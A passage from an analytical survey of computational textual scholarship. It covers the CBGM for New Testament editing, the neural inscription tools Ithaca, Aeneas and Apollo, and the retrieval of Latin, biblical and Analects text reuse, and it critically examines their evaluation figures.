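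Pastorelli's *La mise en œuvre de la cohérence pré-généalogique* (2022) notes that the editors have since used the method for Acts and for Mark, whose edition appeared in 2021. Most readers will see the decisions on Acts in the next edition of Nestle-Aland, the 29th. In July 2026, the Journal of Confessional Bibliology, a religious advocacy site, still called that edition forthcoming.

When the editors can't choose between two readings, they print both by splitting the primary line, the line of the edition that carries the reconstructed text. They did this at 1 John 1:7, where they couldn't decide whether the initial text had a word meaning "but".

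### A loop that can feed itself

The editors derive the ancestor relations from their judgements about readings, then use those relations to help judge readings, which invites a charge of circularity. In 2009, Stephen Carlson described a circle in older practice too, in which critics trusted a manuscript for its good readings and then preferred a reading because good manuscripts had it. He explained Mink's method as an attempt to escape this. Edmondson supports the method but criticises it for, among other things, a "forced feedback loop".

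In the invented example, the loop could inflate the support for W1. Suppose the editors return to the 40 open places and, knowing that W1 leads by 130 to 70, decide all of them for W1. Its lead grows from 60 to 100 without any new evidence. A scholar who sees only the final count of 170 to 70 can't tell how many of those decisions relied on the earlier total.

Defenders can point out that the agreement percentages do not depend on any decision about which reading came first. Mink says they can be established objectively, and they can count against a proposed relationship. For example, if two witnesses agree at only 75 per cent of places but share a reading found nowhere else, two copyists probably introduced it independently. Hanneken, in *Coherence-Based Genealogical Method (CBGM) for Brill, Textual History of the Bible*, says more cautiously that this kind of analysis partly addresses the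 problem of coincidental agreement.

However, the percentages depend on earlier editorial work. If the editors of the invented example split 20 of the 240 differences into three variants each, there would be 280 differences at 3,040 places. Agreement would fall from 92 to 90.8 per cent without any change in the manuscripts. This fall of 1.2 points is larger than the 0.73 points that separated seven potential ancestors of manuscript 1735. In practice, the same division would also change the figures for other pairs, so the ranking might stay the same. Pastorelli published a critique of this part of the method, and INTF replied that critics must not reduce the CBGM to one of its elements.

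A better answer to the charge of circularity is that the editors start with the easy places. INTF's *The Coherence-Based Genealogical Method*, an overview with the same title as Mink's, says that the manuscripts split significantly at only about ten per cent of the places where they vary. Elsewhere, one manuscript or a few depart from a reliable majority, and the direction of change is rarely in much doubt. Decisions that few scholars would dispute can therefore supply most of the totals that the editors use at the difficult places. This makes the reasoning less circular than it first appears, provided the editors keep the easy decisions separate from the difficult ones.

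Mink also stresses that the method makes no textual decisions. Klaus Wachtel, one of the ECM's editors, has said that an editor may go against the general tendency wherever there are good reasons. Editors are therefore responsible for the text, but this doesn't show that the loop adds independent evidence. Edmondson thinks it reasonable to assume that the results will stabilise after enough rounds. Even if they do, that only shows that the decisions no longer conflict with each other, and consistent decisions may still be wrong.

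A check from outside the CBGM is more useful here. Edmondson ran the data for John's Gospel through programs that biologists use to infer how species are related, which do not use the editors' local stemmata. The programs produced groups and structures similar to those of the CBGM, and he concluded that scholars can be confident in its results. This is good evidence that the witnesses the CBGM groups together belong together. It is weaker evidence about which reading came first, where the method is circular, because similar groups do not establish the direction of change. Both analyses also used the same transcriptions of John, so any mistakes in the transcriptions would affect both.

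### Early texts with many errors

In a 2020 article, Carlson argued that the rule for potential ancestors is biased. In an invented example, texts X and Y descend separately from the initial text. X branched off early and picked up 200 changes, while Y comes from a later, more carefully copied line and has 100. Where they differ, Y has the earlier reading 200 times and X only 100, so Y becomes a potential ancestor of X, although X belongs to the older line. Carlson thought this had happened in 1 John, where the rule favoured a later text, manuscript 1739, over Sinaiticus and Codex Alexandrinus. In his view, the bias probably made the omission of "but" at 1 John 1:7 look more likely than it is.

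The easy decisions do not protect the editors against this. In many places where the decision is easy, a single manuscript departs from all the others, and such readings lower the ranking of an early, carelessly copied text.

Mink replied that Carlson had misunderstood the method. Potential ancestors are only candidates, and a witness that isn't a potential ancestor may still turn out to be an ancestor in the final stage of the analysis. Carlson had tested the method on an invented tradition with 18 places of variation, and Mink showed that other trees fit the same 18 places without requiring any lost manuscripts. He also asked why an early error should count for more than an accurate text in a later manuscript.

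Mink is right that failing to find a tree that the data do not single out is not a fault of the method. His point about accuracy is also fair, because a text with a later reading at some place cannot be the source of the earlier one there. But editors consult the diagrams of potential ancestors while they are still choosing readings, as they did with 1 Peter 4:16. If the rule misplaces an early text, the mistake can influence a decision before the final stage of analysis can correct it. At 1 John 1:7 the editors left the question open, so any bias there did not decide the text, though it may have kept a weak reading under consideration.

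### Manuscripts with several sources

In that final stage, the editors look for the smallest set of ancestors that can explain a whole witness. Every reading must either occur in one of these ancestors or be a plausible change from a reading that does. If one ancestor accounts for nearly all the readings and a second accounts for the rest, the witness has two parents in the diagram. Combining these small diagrams gives an overall picture of how the surviving texts relate.

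When a manuscript has two parents in the diagram, its scribe may have worked from two manuscripts, or the mixing may have happened generations earlier, in copies that no longer exist. The diagram omits those lost copies, which keeps it manageable. Edmondson describes a 2004 study of the Letter of James in which Matthew Spencer, Wachtel and Christopher Howe used a network method from biology. Their result contained 82 real manuscripts and 8,517 hypothetical ones.

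An editor who looks only at totals for a whole book can miss one kind of mixture, in which a scribe changed sources partway through. Suppose a scribe copied the first half of a book from manuscript X and the second half from manuscript Y, and each half agrees 98 per cent with its source and 88 per cent with the other manuscript. Over the whole book, the copy agrees 93 per cent with both, so the editor has to compare the halves separately to find the switch.

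*Can the Language of the Collation be Translated into the Language* (2022) discusses methods for placing a new witness in an existing stemma, which could reveal such a switch because the two parts would be placed at different points in the stemma. It proposes using machine translation to place the witness. It also discusses neural networks that infer the relations of four species at a time, though an analysis it cites found them less accurate than standard methods. Applying them to every set of four among 200 manuscripts would require inferring about 65 million small trees.

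An earlier proposal, *Biclustering Readings and Manuscripts via Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2016), groups manuscripts and readings at the same time, with Jude as the test case. It can describe a manuscript as a mixture of several groups, whereas typical clustering programs don't allow for such contamination. An editor could use the mixture to decide which manuscripts to compare passage by passage, but would still have to work out which group had the earlier reading at each place.

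## Restoring and dating Greek and Latin inscriptions

Most Greek and Latin inscriptions survive in one copy, on the original stone or bronze. When a corner breaks off, epigraphers, the scholars who study inscriptions, usually have to restore the missing words from similar texts. This is often possible because ancient decrees, dedications and epitaphs repeat the same formulas. On some Athenian marbles the letters also stand in a regular grid, so an editor can count how many are missing.

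Editors print restored letters in square brackets to show that they are missing from the stone, but readers easily forget this. In 1989 the ancient historian Ernst Badian wrote about "history from square brackets", in which a historian treats an editor's restoration as established fact.

Since 2022, researchers have released neural networks that propose restorations: Ithaca for Greek inscriptions, Aeneas for Latin ones, and Apollo for ancient Greek on any material.

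### How Ithaca fills a gap

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (2022) describes Ithaca, a neural network that Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues built at DeepMind, Google's AI company. They trained it on 78,608 Greek inscriptions from a database kept by the Packard Humanities Institute. During training they hid up to half the letters of a text, had the network guess them, and adjusted its internal numbers to make the right letters more probable next time.

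To restore a gap, the user types in the surviving text with one hyphen for each missing letter. The network computes a probability for every possible letter at every missing position. A search procedure then builds whole restorations, starting at the position where one letter is most clearly more probable than the rest, and lists the twenty most probable. In one Athenian inscription with six letters missing, the top suggestion was *symmachia* ("alliance"), which is correct. *Ekklēsia* ("assembly") and *proxenia* (an honorary tie between a state and a foreigner) ranked lower. In Greek, all three words consist of six letters followed by *-ia*, so they all fit the gap and can only be told apart by context.

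Ithaca also estimates where and when a text was written. It ranks 84 regions of the ancient Mediterranean and gives a probability to each decade from 800 BC to AD 800. A saliency map highlights the words that most influenced the result. For one Athenian inscription, it highlighted the name Nikias and the word for "generals". Nikias was a commander of the Athenian expedition to Sicily, and Ithaca's date of 413 BC agrees with the historians' date of 414–413 BC.

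An epigrapher can assess a reason like that, but the maps can also reveal a less secure one. Ithaca places inscriptions from Delphi very accurately, and the words that most influence those placements are typical of contracts for freeing slaves. More than a thousand such contracts come from Delphi, so the guess is usually right, but Ithaca might well attribute a similar contract from another city to Delphi too.

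Ithaca identified the right region for 70.8 per cent of the texts it had not trained on. Its dates were off by 29.3 years on average, though the median error was only 3 years. Any prediction inside the editors' date range counts as zero error, which makes it easier to score well on vaguely dated texts. If editors date a text only to the "second or third century AD", any prediction within those two hundred years has zero error.

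### Two students and two hours

Assael and colleagues tested restoration by hiding one to ten letters of undamaged text and comparing the answers with the original letters.

| | First answer correct | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| Historians with Ithaca's top twenty | 71.7% | 18.3% |

The "historians" were two graduate students with seven years of training who specialised in Greek history and inscriptions. They could search the training texts for parallels, and they averaged 50 restorations in two hours, or 2.4 minutes each. An editor preparing a publication would spend far longer on a difficult gap. Assael and colleagues say that established specialists would be more capable, and that the experiment was not a direct contest between historians and machines. The abstract, however, reports the rise from 25 to 72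 per cent as a result for "historians".

The students' improvement is far too large to be chance, but their lead over the program alone is less certain. If they made about 100 restorations with Ithaca's help, the margin of error on their 71.7 per cent is roughly nine points, so their true rate could be almost as low as Ithaca's 61.8 per cent. The two figures also come from different sets of texts, since the students restored only a small part of the test set.

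The students chose well from Ithaca's suggestions. Ithaca's list of twenty contained the right answer 78.3 per cent of the time. If the lists were equally good for the students' texts, and the students found no right answers outside them, they picked the right answer about nine times out of ten when it was listed. That is good evidence for using shortlists, but more than a quarter of the students' final answers were still wrong, and with a real damaged inscription nobody could have told them which ones.

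As with the artificial cuneiform fragments, the test was easier than restoring real damage. It gave Ithaca the exact number of missing letters, which an editor may not know when a stone has lost its whole right side. Real breaks also remove several nearby phrases.

In *Apollo Restore* (2026), McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, who built the rival program Apollo, tested Ithaca on 1,482 inscriptions from another collection, again with up to ten letters hidden. Its top twenty suggestions included the right answer only 43 per cent of the time. For real gaps that editors had restored, its first suggestion matched the editor's restoration in 19.4 per cent of cases.

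These figures probably understate how well Ithaca would perform on an ordinary new find. To test it only on new texts, McGovern and colleagues excluded every inscription that shared a run of 25 letters with the collection used to train Ithaca. A standard formula can easily be that long, so the filter removed many of the texts that a program restores best. The rate for newly excavated stones may lie between 43 and 78 per cent.

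### Learning from editors' guesses

Ithaca's training texts include the words that editors put in square brackets. Assael and colleagues kept them to have more text to train on.

Suppose that ten intact stones have formula A, ten have formula B, and forty broken ones could have had either. Editors restored A on all forty because it appeared in the handbook they used. The restored texts now contain A fifty times and B ten times, so a program trained on them will tend to favour A by five to one on the next broken stone, although the intact stones are evenly split. An editor who takes this result as independent support for A is counting the forty handbook-based restorations as evidence.

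The bracketed restorations can also give the program help in the test that nobody has with a real gap. For example, a stone might preserve "the Council" and then break off, and an editor might have restored "and the People" to match. If the test hides "the Council", the program still has "and the People", which is in the text only because the editor had read the hidden words.

Assael and colleagues discuss the problem under the heading "Data circularity". They argue that the method would be truly circular only if Ithaca were presented as finding the one correct answer, whereas its suggestions are hypotheses for a scholar to weigh. In their view, earlier conjectures are plausible restorations that at least one expert accepted, and the program is meant to produce restorations of that kind. They add that Ithaca's method is no more circular than any scholar's.

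This is a fair answer to the charge that the program presents guesses as facts, but it doesn't address the ranking. A human editor can open the forty editions, see the brackets and discount what is inside them, but someone looking at Ithaca's list can't tell how much of a high probability came from text surviving on stones and how much from editors' restorations. Training a second version without the bracketed text and comparing the two lists would show where the restorations affect the ranking, though that version would have less text to learn from.

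The same difficulty affects one of the paper's demonstrations. Ithaca restored all 378 missing letters of an Athenian inscription with 45 mistakes, while its predecessor made 74. Because the original letters are lost, these counts measure disagreement with the standard edition by Rhodes and Osborne.

### Redating Athenian decrees

Dating raises a similar problem, and Ithaca's best-known result is about dates. Many scholars long held that no Athenian public document with the older form of the letter sigma, which has three bars instead of four, could be later than 446/5 BC. They dated a group of decrees about the Athenian empire accordingly. In 1990, photo-enhancement and laser scanning of one of these stones, a treaty with the city of Egesta, moved its date from 458 to 418 BC. Scholars have since proposed dates in the 420s for several others, which affects when Athens is thought to have begun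 treating its allies harshly.

The Packard database still had the old dates for the disputed decrees. Assael and colleagues removed those decrees, trained Ithaca on everything else, and then used it to date them. The old dates differ from the newer ones by 27 years on average, while Ithaca's differ from the newer ones by 5. The decree about Chalcis was traditionally dated to 446/5 BC. Recent scholarship proposes 424/3 BC, and Ithaca's estimate was 420 BC.

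Ithaca worked from typed text, so it could not have used the shape of the sigma, and these decrees were not in its training data. The agreement is therefore some evidence. However, its predictions for the group average 421 BC, and none is earlier than 433. A program that dated nearly every fifth-century Athenian decree to the 420s would have done just as well. Testing Ithaca on decrees that other evidence, such as a known official, firmly dates to the 450s could rule this out. Until then, the laser scan is much stronger evidence, because it comes from the stone itself.

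### Parallels that a historian can open

Aeneas, which many of the same researchers released in July 2025, restores and dates Latin inscriptions and estimates where they came from. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) says they trained it on more than 176,000 texts. Where a photograph exists, the program also uses it to estimate the province. Its top twenty suggestions include the right answer 73 per cent of the time for gaps of known length, up to ten letters, and 58 per cent of the time when the length is unknown.

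The more important addition is a search for parallels. Aeneas turns each inscription into a long list of numbers that represents its wording and its likely date and place, then retrieves the inscriptions with the most similar numbers. It can therefore treat two texts as closely related even if they share no distinctive phrase. When the team entered an altar from Mainz, Aeneas dated it to about AD 214 and placed it in the right province, Germania Superior, according to The Art Newspaper (2025). The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist That Can Date and Decode Ancient Latin* reports that it also identified another altar from the same region as related.

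The ranking of parallels is as opaque as any neural network's, but a historian can read both inscriptions and decide whether they are related. A restoration is harder to check because there may be nothing left to compare it with. The historian should still check that the decisive words in the parallel survive on the stone and are not an editor's restoration, printed in brackets.

Evans (2025), a historian at Macquarie University, makes much the same distinction in *AI for the ancient world*. He expects Aeneas to speed up the search for parallels dramatically and to help epigraphers work outside the regions and periods they know. But he thinks its ability to fill gaps of unknown length probably has the least practical value, though it may seem the most exciting feature. These restorations are speculative, like those human editors also make, and can mislead unwary readers just as easily. He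 wants researchers to check the results against standard reference works and, ideally, the original object.

Other outside opinions in The Debrief are mostly favourable but qualified. Anne Rogerson, a Latin scholar in Sydney, called the program's output a rational guess based on evidence. Charles Kuper of the University of Tennessee said that Roman inscriptions suit such tools because they are formulaic, and agreed that unusual texts may remain difficult. The writer Jason Colavito ran a small test, typing in about two-thirds of a complete first-century inscription from Germany. Aeneas got the style, the approximate date and the common words right, but got the names and numbers badly wrong.

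That is one inscription, but the result is unsurprising. The surviving words of a formula can be used to predict the missing ones, but they are little help in working out who put up the stone or how much they paid. Historians often care most about those details.

### Did the historians have reason to be more confident?

The Aeneas team ran a larger study than the one for Ithaca. Twenty-three people with epigraphic expertise, from master's students to professors, worked under a time limit on 60 inscriptions from the test set. They restored, dated and placed texts first on their own, and then with Aeneas's parallels alone or with its parallels and predictions together. Predicting the Past's *Aeneas*, a page about the project, gives the figures for restoration and place, and The Debrief those for dates:

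| | Character error rate | Right province | Average dating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 39.0% | 27.0% | 31 years |
| Aeneas alone | 23.1% | 66.7% | 13 years |
| Historians with Aeneas | 21.4% | better than either | 14 years |

The historians found the parallels useful starting points in 90 per cent of cases, and their confidence in key tasks rose by 44 per cent, according to the publisher's press release on Scimex, *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts*.

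On average, the historians became both more confident and more accurate. They had good reason to trust Aeneas, which did much better on all three tasks than they did working alone. Their own contribution is less clear. They lowered the character error rate to 1.7 points below the program's own, but on dates they did slightly worse than if they had copied its answer. Part of their improvement could also have come from looking at the same inscription a second time.

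Judging whether people could tell good suggestions from bad ones requires separate confidence ratings for right and wrong answers, but the press release gives only the average rise. Suppose historians' confidence starts at 50 on a hundred-point scale, and they end up with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. If their confidence rises to 72 for every answer, the increase is 44 per cent. The average is also 72 if their confidence rises to about 87 for the right answers and stays at 50 for the wrong ones. Only in the second case can their confidence help them decide which answers to recheck, because in the first they have also become surer of their mistakes.

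The unaided historians' low scores partly reflect specialisation, since Evans notes that epigraphers tend to focus on particular regions or periods. Most of the sixty inscriptions, which came from all over the Roman world, would fall outside any one person's specialism, so the 31-year error is an estimate of how well a good epigrapher dates unfamiliar material in a hurry. Epigraphers often face this situation, and it is probably where Aeneas helps most.

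### Two peaks for the *Res Gestae*

The team also tried Aeneas on the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. Historians disagree about when he composed it. Aeneas's date estimate had two peaks, a small one around 10–1 BC and a larger one around AD 10–20, matching the two main positions. Showing the whole distribution was sensible because an average can mislead. If the peaks were at 5 BC and AD 15 with weights of 30 and 70 per cent, the average would fall between them, at about AD 9.

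Google DeepMind presents the result as a new, quantitative way to approach an old dispute. Thea Sommerschield, who co-led the research, says in Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* that the result matches the disagreement among scholars, which supports using Aeneas for such tasks.

The match is weaker support than it seems. Aeneas learned to date Latin from inscriptions that historians had already dated, so its estimates may simply reflect their reasoning. The two peaks could also come from the content of the text. It lists titles and monuments from different decades of Augustus's long career, and a program that relies on such features may find it similar to inscriptions from both periods even if he wrote all of it in one year. The height of the second peak is therefore not a good reason to think the later date is more likely. A more convincing test would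 use a dispute that new physical evidence has since settled, as the laser scan settled the date of the Egesta decree.

Aeneas also found parallels between the *Res Gestae* and Roman legal documents, a connection that historians had not noted before, according to Science News. Specialists can check these parallels by reading the documents, whatever they think of the two peaks.

### Apollo

In September 2026 the Austrian Academy of Sciences and the AI company Mistral released Apollo, a large language model for ancient Greek. McGovern and colleagues built it by training an existing Mistral model further on about 600 million words of Greek from antiquity to 1900, including papyri, inscriptions and printed editions. Apollo takes the text before and after a gap and writes whatever best connects them.

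Apollo does not require the user to specify the length of a gap. This matters most for papyri, where a scribe could squeeze ten letters into a space that looks big enough for four. Apollo was trained with a mix of exact lengths, ranges, wrong lengths and no length at all, so that it would not rely too much on this information. On everyday papyri such as letters and receipts, its first suggestion was right 43 per cent of the time with the correct length and 33 per cent with none, averaged over gaps of 1 to 20 letters. For inscriptions, the figure with the correct length was 25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for Ithaca.

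The version of Ithaca in this comparison could not handle gaps of unknown length. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced an upgrade that can, so Apollo seems to have beaten the older version.

McGovern and colleagues also argue that very short gaps, which editors can fill without help, inflated earlier scores. About 69 per cent of the gaps in their own labelled test data are one to three letters long. The criticism only partly applies to Ithaca's original test, which gave equal weight to each length from one to ten letters but included no longer gaps.

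To train Apollo, the researchers first filled in all existing scholarly restorations to get a clean text, then hid new stretches of it. The letters that Apollo has to predict are all securely read, which is an improvement, but the text around them still includes editors' guesses, now without brackets. The paper says in bold type that Apollo is never shown scholarly restorations during training, yet the same sentence describes this procedure. The problem with formula A and formula B is smaller here than with Ithaca, but it remains.

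### What the 77 per cent means

The most quoted result comes from a blind study with 20 experts. They rated Apollo's suggestions at least as good as human restorations in 77 per cent of cases, and better in 16 to 20 per cent, according to the academy's press release *KI spricht Altgriechisch* (OTS, 2026).

Of those cases, the experts judged only the ones where Apollo's first suggestion differed from the published restoration. The two matched for 63 per cent of gaps in everyday papyri, and the researchers counted these suggestions as equally good without asking anyone. The experts rated Apollo equal or better in 36.7 per cent of the disagreements. Since disagreements made up 37 per cent of the gaps, this adds about 14 percentage points to the 63, for a total of 77 per cent. Buyukyildirim (2026) correctly reports in *Meet Apollo, the First AI That Reads Ancient Greek* that the "16 to 20 per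 cent" is also a share of the disagreements.

The paper's figures allow the same calculation for inscriptions, where the result is less impressive:

| Share of all restored gaps | Everyday papyri | Inscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo and the editor agree | 63% | 48% |
| They differ, experts prefer Apollo | 6% | 10% |
| They differ, experts find them equal | 8% | 9% |
| They differ, experts prefer the editor | 20% | 29% |
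| They differ, other answers | 3% | 4% |

For inscriptions, experts judged Apollo's restorations at least as good as the editor's 67 per cent of the time, but they preferred the editor's about three times as often as Apollo's. Even so, specialists liked the program's reading better than the published one in 6 or 10 per cent of gaps, which makes its suggestions well worth an editor's attention. The experts were judging plausibility, and neither they nor the original editor could check a restoration against the lost text. An editor who had the object to hand may also have chosen a less natural phrase because the space was too narrow for the obvious one, and blind judges working from a transcription would mark that down.

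A timed test had mixed results. Experts restored texts with several gaps, half of them with Apollo and half with ordinary database searches. Apollo saved 1.3 minutes per text on average, but people were faster with it on only 11 of the 20 texts, close to what chance would give. It seems to have helped more with the restorations themselves than with speed. For instance, one tax receipt is signed by a man called Germanos, whose name also fits a gap elsewhere in the text. Both experts who had Apollo restored the name there, but only one of the four without Apollo did. The paper gives two similar cases, presumably chosen because they went well. These cases show that a list of suggestions can help a hurried expert notice things they would otherwise miss, which is the reverse of automation bias.

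Apollo made mistakes that an epigrapher would notice. Two evaluators found that it favoured what is common in papyri, for example taking a word in an inscription to mean bedding when it meant street paving. Evaluators marked 15 restorations individually, judging 11 correct or plausible and 4 wrong or unlikely.

The paper's main example is a philosophical papyrus from Herculaneum, carbonised by Vesuvius and published in 2026, too late to be in the training data. Its editors had suggested two ways to fill a gap in one sentence, with phrases meaning that we are "by nature base" or "to do as is in our nature". Apollo ranked "by nature diverse" first and the editors' second suggestion next. The researchers then replaced an earlier word with an alternative from the editors' notes, and Apollo moved "to do as is in our nature" to the top. McGovern and colleagues adopt this version and say that images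 of the papyrus strongly support it. They credit Apollo with improving the published text, but both parts of the new reading were already in the edition. Apollo helped show that they belong together, after a scholar had thought of trying the other word.

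## Searching for quotations and allusions

Epigraphers mostly use parallels to fill gaps. Literary scholars also study them to learn which books a writer knew and how he used them. When a girl named Demetrias vowed to remain a virgin, the Christian scholar Jerome wrote that her family's voices stuck in their throats. Virgil had said almost the same of Aeneas, terrified by his wife's ghost while Troy burned, and Jerome's educated readers would have known the phrase.

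A quotation keeps the wording of its source, while an allusion recalls an earlier passage using few or none of its words. Commentators used to find both largely from memory. Programs can now suggest possible matches, but matching two passages with different content is much harder than matching two copies of the same text.

### Nothing is hard for lovers

In a treatise on oratory, Cicero writes *nihil difficile amanti puto*, "I think nothing is difficult for a lover". Jerome writes *nihil amantibus durum est, nullus difficilis cupienti labor*, "nothing is hard for lovers, no labour is difficult for one who desires". Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues (2026) present this pair as an allusion in *Loci Similes*, a set of test data for Latin.

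A search for Cicero's exact words finds only *nihil*, because Latin words change their endings. The Tesserae project (early 2010s) looks for pairs of words that two texts share and can ignore the endings, so it could also match "lover" and "difficult". *QuotationFinder* (2016) describes a similar tool that gives 3 points for a word in the same form, 2 for the same word in another form, and 1 for a synonym or a word from the same root. Jerome's sentence would score 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 out of 9 for Cicero's three main words, and a scholar can see where every point came from.

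This kind of matching fails when the passages have too few words in common. *Bioinformatics and Classical Literary Study* (2016) discusses an echo of Virgil in Lucan's epic that Tesserae cannot find because the two phrases share only one word. The case for the echo rests partly on the similar sound of *commune* and *immane*.

Sentence embeddings can avoid this problem. A neural network represents each sentence as a vector, or list of numbers, as Aeneas does with inscriptions. A program then compares two vectors, **u** and **v**, by their cosine similarity, **u**·**v** / (|**u**||**v**|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A well-trained network should put Jerome's sentence near Cicero's even if they share no words.

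However, each sentence gets only one list, so a short allusion can get lost in a long sentence. In another letter, Jerome writes "Understand yourself!" and then immediately praises holy simplicity over wordy rusticity. The program that Schelb and colleagues tested did not connect this with Cicero's sentence about the saying "know yourself", probably because most of Jerome's passage is about something else.

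*Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) notes that earlier programs for Latin locate a parallel without describing how the later writer changed it. A large language model can read both passages together, mark the words that correspond and describe the change. Here it might point out that Jerome changes the lover from singular to plural and then repeats the thought in other words. But no program can tell from these two sentences whether Jerome was thinking of Cicero. The idea that love makes light of difficulty is a commonplace, and the model's explanation would sound just as plausible if Jerome had picked it up in conversation.

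### The test on Latin authors

Schelb and colleagues collected 1,490 borrowings by Jerome, the Christian writer Lactantius and the epic poet Valerius Flaccus. Their full dataset has 85,254 sentences by these three writers and 90,546 by eleven classical authors. That makes 7.7 billion possible sentence pairs, or about five million for each known borrowing.

Most of the borrowings come from earlier datasets. Four Latinists checked 275 more that a search for shared words had found. They asked whether the shared words were rare and whether the expression occurred elsewhere in Latin literature. Above all, they asked whether the earlier passage added something that a reader could not get from the later one alone. They rejected phrases such as *puncto temporis*, "in a moment", which any Latin author might use.

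A mechanical rule then separated quotations from allusions by counting two shared words close together as a "verbatim reference". Anyone can repeat this step, but it doesn't always give the label a reader would choose. The sentence about lovers seems to meet the rule, since *nihil* stands next to *amantibus*.

The older method, BM25, did surprisingly well against sentence embeddings. It counts shared words, giving rare ones more weight, and put the right source among its top hundred results for 78 per cent of verbatim references and 29 per cent of allusions. The best sentence embeddings reached 64 and 21 per cent. Schelb and colleagues suggest that Latin endings cause problems for networks that split words into pieces. The test also favours word counting a little, because the 275 extra borrowings came from a search for shared words.

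The most useful arrangement combined the approaches. BM25 chose the likeliest sources for each sentence, and a neural network that reads both sentences together accepted or rejected each pair. An average test set had about 282 later sentences, 565 earlier ones and 294 known borrowings:

| Candidates per sentence from BM25 | Pairs left for a scholar to read | Known borrowings among them | Precision | Recall |
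|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 321 | 127 | 40% | 43% |
| 20 | 777 | 157 | 20% | 53% |
| 100 | 1,901 | 185 | 10% | 63% |
| All | 3,347 | 197 | 6% | 67% |

A philologist who reads 1,901 pairs instead of 321 finds 58 more borrowings, or about one for every 27 extra pairs. That may be worthwhile for a commentary on one book, but hardly for a survey of everything Jerome wrote. A real search would also be harder than the test, because known borrowings made up about one in 540 pairs in the test sets, compared with one in five million in the full collection.

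Jerome writes that he fears everything, even what is safe (*omnia etiam tuta timeo*), "as the pagan poet says". The program wrongly matched this to a letter in which Cicero says *omnia timeo*, "I fear everything". Jerome meant Virgil's description of Dido, *omnia tuta timens*, "fearing all things, even safe ones". The word "safe" and Jerome's mention of a poet both point to Virgil. Virgil's line shares three of Jerome's main words and Cicero's shares only two, although Schelb and colleagues describe Virgil's as the one with less overlap.

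Published scholarship had already recorded 1,489 of the 1,490 borrowings, so the recall figures measure how well a program finds what commentators have found. A real borrowing that no one has recorded counts as a false match until somebody recognises it, which is why Schelb and colleagues treat their precision figures as lower bounds.

### The right verse and the parallel verse

Early Christian writers quote the Bible constantly, and editors have long indexed these quotations. *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis* (de la Selle, 2026) draws on these indexes for an unusually large set of 2,936 sentences by Augustine, Jerome and Athanasius that are known to reuse the Bible. The study separates detection (deciding whether a sentence reuses the Bible) from retrieval (finding the verse).

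Two of the programs started from the same Latin language model and needed no labelled examples. De la Selle trained one to rebuild sentences after deleting 60 per cent of their contents. The other processed each sentence twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Training pushed the two resulting lists of numbers together and pushed other sentences away. If *s*ᵢᵢ is the similarity between the two versions of sentence *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ its similarity to sentence *j*, training minimises

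−log [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / 0.05) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / 0.05)],

where the sum includes sentence *i* itself. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies small differences, so a sentence that is less similar by 0.2 counts for only about a fifty-fifth as much (exp(−4)). The network therefore learns mostly from near misses, which is useful practice for ranking verses.

The program trained to rebuild sentences was slightly better at detecting biblical reuse in Augustine's *De Trinitate*. Given one sentence that reuses the Bible and one that doesn't, it scored the sentence with the reuse higher 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the other program. The other program was better at finding the verse being reused. It ranked the correct verse first for 61 per cent of the sentences with a reuse, compared with 40 per cent, and had it in the top ten for 75 per cent. These figures for finding verses cover only sentences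 that editors had already marked as reusing the Bible. An editor with an unmarked text needs to detect the reuses and then find the verses, and de la Selle left testing the two steps together for later work.

Passim, a program that looks for matching runs of words, ranked the right verse first only 25 per cent of the time, even after tuning. This doesn't contradict the Latin test in which word counting won, because BM25, the word-counting method, needs only single words in common, and de la Selle did not include it.

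The retrieval score can count useful answers as errors, because the Bible repeats and quotes itself. "Love your neighbour as yourself" comes from Leviticus, and several New Testament books quote it. If the editor's index gives only Matthew and the program returns Romans, the test counts an error. A scholar might well want the verse from Romans, perhaps because it explains a small difference in Augustine's wording, but it is the wrong answer for someone asking which Gospel Augustine was preaching on. De la Selle notes that the indexes rarely record the Bible's internal parallels, so the 61 per cent probably understates how often the program returned a useful verse. Detection scores, however, can be too high, since a sentence may score highly just because it sounds biblical.

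Misread letters do far more damage. When de la Selle introduced errors into about 5 per cent of the characters to imitate automatic transcription, the figure fell from 61 per cent to 20. Retraining the program on the damaged text raised it only to 24.

### Language models on the *Analects*

Wang, Si and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, used language models to look for text reuse between the *Analects*, a collection of sayings of Confucius, and the *Book of Han*, a first-century Chinese history. In each of 2,400 comparisons, a model received one whole book of the *Analects* and one whole scroll of the history. It had to identify any reuse, label its form and purpose, and give the exact position of the words in both texts.

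A separate program then looked up those positions and rejected any pair whose quoted words were not there. Wang and colleagues added this check because language models asked for parallels write fluently but sometimes produce "unanchored or fabricated parallels". The program rejected about a quarter of attempts to record a pair, and one of the twelve models accounted for two-thirds of those rejections.

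The models found reuse that word matching would miss. About a quarter of the pairs that experts accepted share no run of three characters. For these pairs, Wang and colleagues gave an embedding program the exact wording from the history, which no real search would have in advance. It still placed the right *Analects* sentence in its top ten only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for closer quotations.

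Two earlier scholars who counted quotations of the *Analects* in the *Book of Han* by hand reported 237 and 447. Each model alone found between 323 and 572 pairs that the experts accepted. This comparison may slightly overstate how well the models did, because the study counts two candidates as different pairs if one begins or ends a character later than the other. The same rule helps explain why the twelve models together produced 2,533 accepted pairs, over four times as many as any one of them.

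### 55 per cent or 99 per cent correct

Two experts independently judged all 3,489 distinct candidates, and a third settled their disagreements:

| Judge | Candidates accepted | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter expert | 1,930 | 55.3% |
| Final decision, after the third expert | 2,533 | 72.6% |
| More lenient expert | 3,469 | 99.4% |

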